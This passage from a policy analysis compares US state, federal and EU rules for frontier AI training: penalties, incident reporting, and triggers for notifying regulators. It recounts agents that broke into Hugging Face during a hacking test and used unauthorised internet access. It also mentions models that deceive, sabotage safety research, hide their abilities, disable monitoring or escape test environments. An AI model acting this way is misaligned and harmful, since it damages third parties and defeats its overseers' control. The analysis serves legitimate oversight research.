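|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, through a court | 5 hours |
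| New York | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Attorney general, through a court | 5 hours, then 15 |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Attorney general, through a court | 5 hours, then 15 |
| EU | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Commission | About 62 days, if turnover is €10 billion and a euro is worth a dollar |

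If following the framework on day 56 meant suspending training for two weeks, the idle chips would cost $67.2 million. If the company ignored the threshold and a court counted that as one violation in each state, it would pay at most $2 million. A company that cared only about money would keep training even if it were certain to be caught. The gap might be smaller, because the company could use the chips for other work, or much larger if a rival released a better model during those two weeks.

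Neither state defines "violation", so each day of forbidden training might count as a separate one, which would change the result. Fourteen violations could cost $14 million in California and $40 million in New York, which together come close to the cost of the suspension. But the RAISE Act's penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement applies "for each day", and its larger penalties have no such wording, which suggests New York's legislature didn't intend them to build up daily.

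Skipped tests are easier to count. A company that missed all six fortnightly tests might have committed six violations, with penalties of up to $6 million in California and $16 million in New York. Together, those maximum penalties are only about 5% of the $418 million the whole run costs in chip time.

The EU maximum is more serious for a big company. Once annual turnover passes €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover instead of €15 million, so it grows with the business. The Commission could still impose far less for one missed test.

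### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The first prominent accusation came in February, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework required special safeguards intended to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

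OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

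That reading makes some practical sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project objected that the company's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

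If OpenAI's clarification of the text at release materially changed the framework, the 30-day rule on publishing changes applied. If it changed nothing, the original wording had to support OpenAI's reading. A court might interpret an ambiguous promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, but SB 53 has no rule on this.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No official finding on the complaint has become public since.

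### Missing risk tiers and the November lawsuit

The Midas Project made a second complaint in September, alleging at least three violations. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

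OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation. This is a weak answer if the newer document is the one SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. The Midas Project also points out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control.

The September complaint looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends less on interpreting an unclear sentence. Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, leaving them out of the transparency report could itself be a violation, because the results of such assessments belong there.

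The Midas Project could make both complaints because OpenAI had released the models and published reports on them, which the watchdog compared with the company's promises. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.3-Codex for its own engineers, it would not have had to publish a report for the watchdog to check.

California's November lawsuit concerns models in testing. Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its monitoring. These allegations resemble two of the violations SB 53 penalises, but the complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute.

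Those laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. According to Boone, the surrender of profits that the state is seeking could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million per violation. SB 53 expressly leaves such remedies available. But a public nuisance claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI's testing endangered the public, whereas under SB 53 it would only have to prove that the company broke its published framework.

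## Proposals to extend legal duties to the training stage

Cal OES judged the Hugging Face break-in under a law that California wrote after rejecting a stricter one. New York and the federal government also adopted tougher rules for the training stage, then dropped them. Several of these abandoned ideas have returned since July 2026, one of them at OpenAI's request.

### SB 1047 and the off switch

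The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, and the ability to shut down the whole system if the model proved dangerous (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

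The California Legislature's final text counted stopping the training run as part of a full shutdown, and it would have required the developer to state in writing, in advance, when it would order one. The example company would have needed both the ability to carry out a full shutdown and the written conditions on day 1.

But even this bill would not have directly ordered a company to stop training a dangerous model. It would have banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (broadly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage), but exempted training and reasonable evaluation. After the positive test on day 56, the company would have had to stop only under conditions it had chosen itself. The bill would have mattered more on day 90, when engineers started using the model for ordinary work. The company would have had to assess the model first, and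 could not have allowed that use if the risk was unreasonable.

SB 1047 also defined an incident much more broadly. A developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or about a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This duty would have applied even if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one.

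On 20 July 2026, OpenAI connected its models to the attack, so it would probably have owed California a report by 23 July. It might have owed one much sooner, because the unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May looks like a failure of controls. OpenAI could have argued that the access didn't demonstrably raise the risk of a catastrophe, but it couldn't have relied on the absence of deception.

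In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

Governor Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. His request for evidence was more reasonable in 2024, when no developer had yet disclosed a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

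Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, and others told Mission Local that abandoning SB 1047 now looks like a mistake. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have put state AI policy about two years ahead. That may be right for outside audits, which the bill would have required from 2026. But it's doubtful that the off switch would have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing.

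If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. For the example run, those fines would be about $42 million and $125 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

### New York's first RAISE Act

The text New York's legislature passed in June 2025 closely resembled SB 1047. It required developers to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours. The term covered unrequested autonomous behaviour, stolen or escaped weights, and critical failures of controls, but only if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

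The June text also required a company to write and publish a safety protocol before starting a training run large enough to bring it under the act for the first time. Companies already covered by the act had until deployment, but the text counted a company's own use of a model as deployment unless the use was for training, evaluation or legal compliance. The example company would therefore have needed adequate safeguards by day 90, and couldn't have given the model to its engineers if doing so created an unreasonable risk.

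This version was due to take effect in March 2026, 90 days after it became law. The New York State Senate's amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027. Without the amendment, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack to New York by 23 July, subject to the same argument about increased risk.

Governor Hochul presented the new version as a common benchmark with California. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued more fully for matching state laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), saying that a patchwork of rules confuses consumers, is hard to enforce and diverts developers' resources from safety. Those are decent reasons for two states to have the same law, but not for choosing the weaker one, since California could have brought its law closer to New York's earlier version.

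### Executive Order 14110 and reports to Washington

For a little over a year, the federal government had a rule that applied directly to training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so the order also covered some of the small specialised models that Newsom later worried about.

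A company had to report its current and planned training, how it protected that training and the resulting weights, and the results of safety tests. The tests covered whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop and whether it could find and exploit software flaws. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter, but never finalised it.

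Of the American texts discussed here, this order came closest to covering the example company's result on day 56. The company would have had to tell the federal government about the run before it started and include the biological test in a later report, even if no employee was using the model. But the order asked for the test results of any "developed" model, and a lawyer could have argued that a half-trained checkpoint wasn't one.

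In July 2026, the government would have known from quarterly reports that OpenAI's unreleased research model existed, and perhaps how well its predecessors could hack. But the reports wouldn't have given timely warning of the attack, because the order had no separate deadline for reporting incidents.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he issued a replacement that described the previous administration's AI policies as barriers to American innovation. This is a weak reason for revoking the reporting rule in particular, because a company already has to know how much computation it plans to use and what its tests found, and the order didn't require permission to train.

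### How SB 53 shrank

In September 2025, days before the final votes on California's SB 53, amendments narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it.

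The amendments limited critical safety incidents involving stolen weights or loss of control to events that caused actual injury. Without this requirement, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control within 15 days, whether or not the agents had deceived anyone.

The amendments also made assessments of internal models confidential, with only a summary going to Cal OES. They removed independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and ended the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. The committee did not justify each cut separately. It observed that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, which makes a confidential summary a rather weak substitute for the full assessments.

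### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI published a request to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models for "potential serious incidents" during training or evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to prevent models from getting around their developer's internal controls.

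A legal duty to run monitoring might have done more in July 2026 than any of the other proposals, because OpenAI's monitoring system was not running and would have raised the alarm before the break-in if it had been. The wording OpenAI published doesn't explicitly require a report to the state, so California would have to add that requirement if it wanted to be told of an alarm.

The definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but covers little else. It leaves out the example company's biological result, which involves no third party. It also leaves out a model that disables its developer's own monitoring, and one that deletes a hospital's files without reading them. The word "could" helps a little, because the developer would have to look for dangerous conduct before a victim lost any data.

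Five weeks earlier, Lehane had warned states against "mission creep" and said they shouldn't conduct highly technical reviews. The request is compatible with that position because the developer would do the monitoring and the state wouldn't have to evaluate anything.

OpenAI also had little to lose from its request. Fortune reports that OpenAI's stronger security for training and evaluation took "substantial engineering work", and a legal duty would require similar work from rivals that hadn't done it. OpenAI says it went further with Astra by monitoring all of Astra's activity and requiring an alignment test before wider use within the company. The request doesn't include the alignment test. The proposal could still be good even though it serves OpenAI's interests, but California has no reason to limit itself to the definition OpenAI chose.

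### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

Two years after his veto, Newsom asked for many of the same things. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, imposes no duties on developers. It gives the Government Operations Agency three deadlines:

- 16 November 2026 for recommendations on strengthening the state's AI safety laws;
- 1 May 2027 for the criteria that independent verification organisations must meet, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires;
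- 1 December 2027 for a step towards the state's new register of AI auditors.

The recommendations had to cover four ideas. The first three would require large developers to let auditors work inside their laboratories, submit their frameworks and risk assessments to outside verification, and build a "kill switch" that an independent party checks regularly. The fourth would widen the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those that companies had recently reported. This would partly reverse the amendments of September 2025.

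According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a report California published on 18 November recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment. It also proposes letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

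Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) gives more detail. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. They would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which could reveal a lot about models that are never released. State officials might assign auditors to developers, because an auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to avoid criticizing it. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the companies.

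The 48-hour period would have ended on 22 July 2026, a day after OpenAI's public announcement. The shutdown power would have achieved nothing, since it is for companies that refuse to contain a model. Hugging Face had already stopped the agents by the time OpenAI realised they were its own. Independent testers working with OpenAI during training had a better chance of affecting the outcome, because the warning signs were present from late May.

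California's next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the Legislature on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, but an ordinary bill that becomes law in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028. The example company's training run will be over by then, so new rules could apply to it only if the Legislature passes an urgent measure by a two-thirds vote.

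The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, which appeared eight days before the recommendations, is more cautious. Singer and colleagues write that regulating early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may leave society exposed. They call SB 53 a critical first step and want it to produce evidence for later laws. But they say California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthen its system for evaluating models and respond to self-improving AI. Their approach depends on evidence such as incident reports, but Cal OES received no mandatory report on the Hugging Face attack.

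### What New York can do without a new law

Section 1429 of the RAISE Act already allows the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services to consider additional reporting requirements, so the office may not need new legislation. Examples in the New York State Senate's text include information after a critical safety incident, and plans and protocols for sharing that information.

The office can't rewrite the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. It could probably require a separate report for events that don't meet that definition, such as an agent escaping a test environment without deceiving anyone. If such a rule and the act had both been in force, with the act's usual 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to file a report by 23 July 2026. If the office also required notice when a model crosses the developer's own threshold, the example company would have to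 report its biological result by day 59.

The act exempts critical safety incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law, but it doesn't mention new kinds of report that the office creates under section 1429. A notice that a model has dangerous biological abilities, for example, could be withheld only under general exemptions, such as those for trade secrets and public safety. The office would be wise to settle how such notices will be protected before asking for them.

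### The bills in Congress

Federal legislation could make all the state proposals irrelevant. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

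Under the proposal, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. SB 53 uses the same numbers, but to define which risks a company must manage rather than when the government may act.

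The word "imminent" is the main weakness. On day 56, the example company's model can give expert help with a biological weapon, but it is on a secure server and the public can't use it. An evaluator could honestly conclude that no harm was imminent and so have nothing to report. The government would also have struggled to block OpenAI's models in July 2026, because the Hugging Face attack came nowhere near causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

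Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argues that it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic told Politico that its proposals were "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June.

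Both approaches could take some powers away from the states. Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws, although *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite that part because the wording wasn't precise enough. A bipartisan House draft from earlier in 2026 would have suspended state AI laws for three years. If the FRONTIER Act does the same, the example company might no longer have to follow its framework or send quarterly summaries under state law. The effect on public safety would depend on the federal duties that replaced these state duties. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

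### Would early reports be any use?

The usual objection to reporting test results is that regulators would receive too many false alarms. This is partly right. Suppose the example company tests for the Code's four risks at each of its six fortnightly sessions, for a total of 24 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%.

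Requiring a second positive result before the company has to report would reduce this to about 6%. But if each test misses a real ability 30% of the time, requiring two positives in a row would catch it only 49% of the time. It is more sensible to confirm the result with a slower, better test than to repeat the same one. The law could give the company a week to run the better test, and require a report if the company can't rule the ability out.

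The certainty a law requires should also depend on the action that follows. A mistaken notice wastes an afternoon of an official's time, while wrongly ordering the example company to stop training costs it $4.8 million a day in idle chips. A state could reasonably ask for notice of a suspected ability but require much stronger evidence before ordering a halt.

Leaks are a more serious worry. A government file that lists which unreleased models can help make biological weapons would be very useful to a thief. But the first notice can be brief. It could identify the type of ability and what the company is doing about it, and leave out the prompts, the detailed results and the location of the weights. Officials who need more detail could read it at the company.

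Some critics doubt that regulators could use evaluation results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related objection, that OpenAI's proposed federal framework relies on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. A score of 61% on a laboratory-planning test would mean little to an emergency official, and the same score could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

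That is a good argument against sending officials raw scores, but a weaker one against telling them that a company has crossed its own threshold, because the company has already interpreted the score. Common state standards, which the November report recommends, would make such notices easier to compare. Governments can also hire experts. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at Cal OES. Independent evaluators could help too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong outside verification, the state may be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

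The most serious objection to a duty to report test results is that companies might test less. If only a positive result triggers a report, a company that doesn't test has nothing to report. SB 53 already has this problem, since its quarterly summaries cover only assessments that the developer chooses to make. Companies have their own reasons to test, including the fear of releasing something dangerous, but those reasons are weakest for a model that may never be released. A reporting duty therefore probably needs a minimum testing schedule as well.

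### Computation, test results or incidents

Each proposal has to name the event that starts the duty. On the example run, the three main candidates occur weeks apart.

| Trigger | When it occurs | What the authority learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Day 29, at 10^26 operations, or earlier if planned computation counts | A large model is in training | Doesn't show whether the model is dangerous |
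| Test result | Day 56 | The model can give expert help with a biological weapon | Depends on when and how well the company tests |
| Incident | Day 102, when the company discovers the break-in | What the model did and to whom | Harm may already have occurred |

A trigger based on training computation is the hardest to evade, because an outsider can check the developer's reported total against the chips it used. But computation is an imperfect measure of danger, so the trigger would miss a model that was trained with less computation but was unusually good at biology. Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

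A test result gives the most useful warning. In the example run, it comes 46 days before the company learns of the break-in, early enough to tighten security and keep the model away from the engineers. But a duty that began with the result could still begin too late, as it would have in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the test meant to measure their hacking ability.

An incident trigger requires the least judgement about what a model might do, if its definition of an incident doesn't require injury or deception. It is also the only one of the three triggers that would clearly have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Its obvious defect is that the authorities may hear nothing until someone other than the developer has become a victim.

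A legislature could combine these triggers, using computation to decide when testing must start, a confirmed result to require notice, and an incident to require an urgent report. If a state required tests at 10^26 operations and every 14 days afterwards, with notice within 72 hours of a confirmed positive, the example company would test on days 29, 43 and 57. If it took a week to confirm a positive result from the third test, the company would have to notify the state by day 67, which is 68 days before the planned release and 113 days before the quarterly summary due on day 180.
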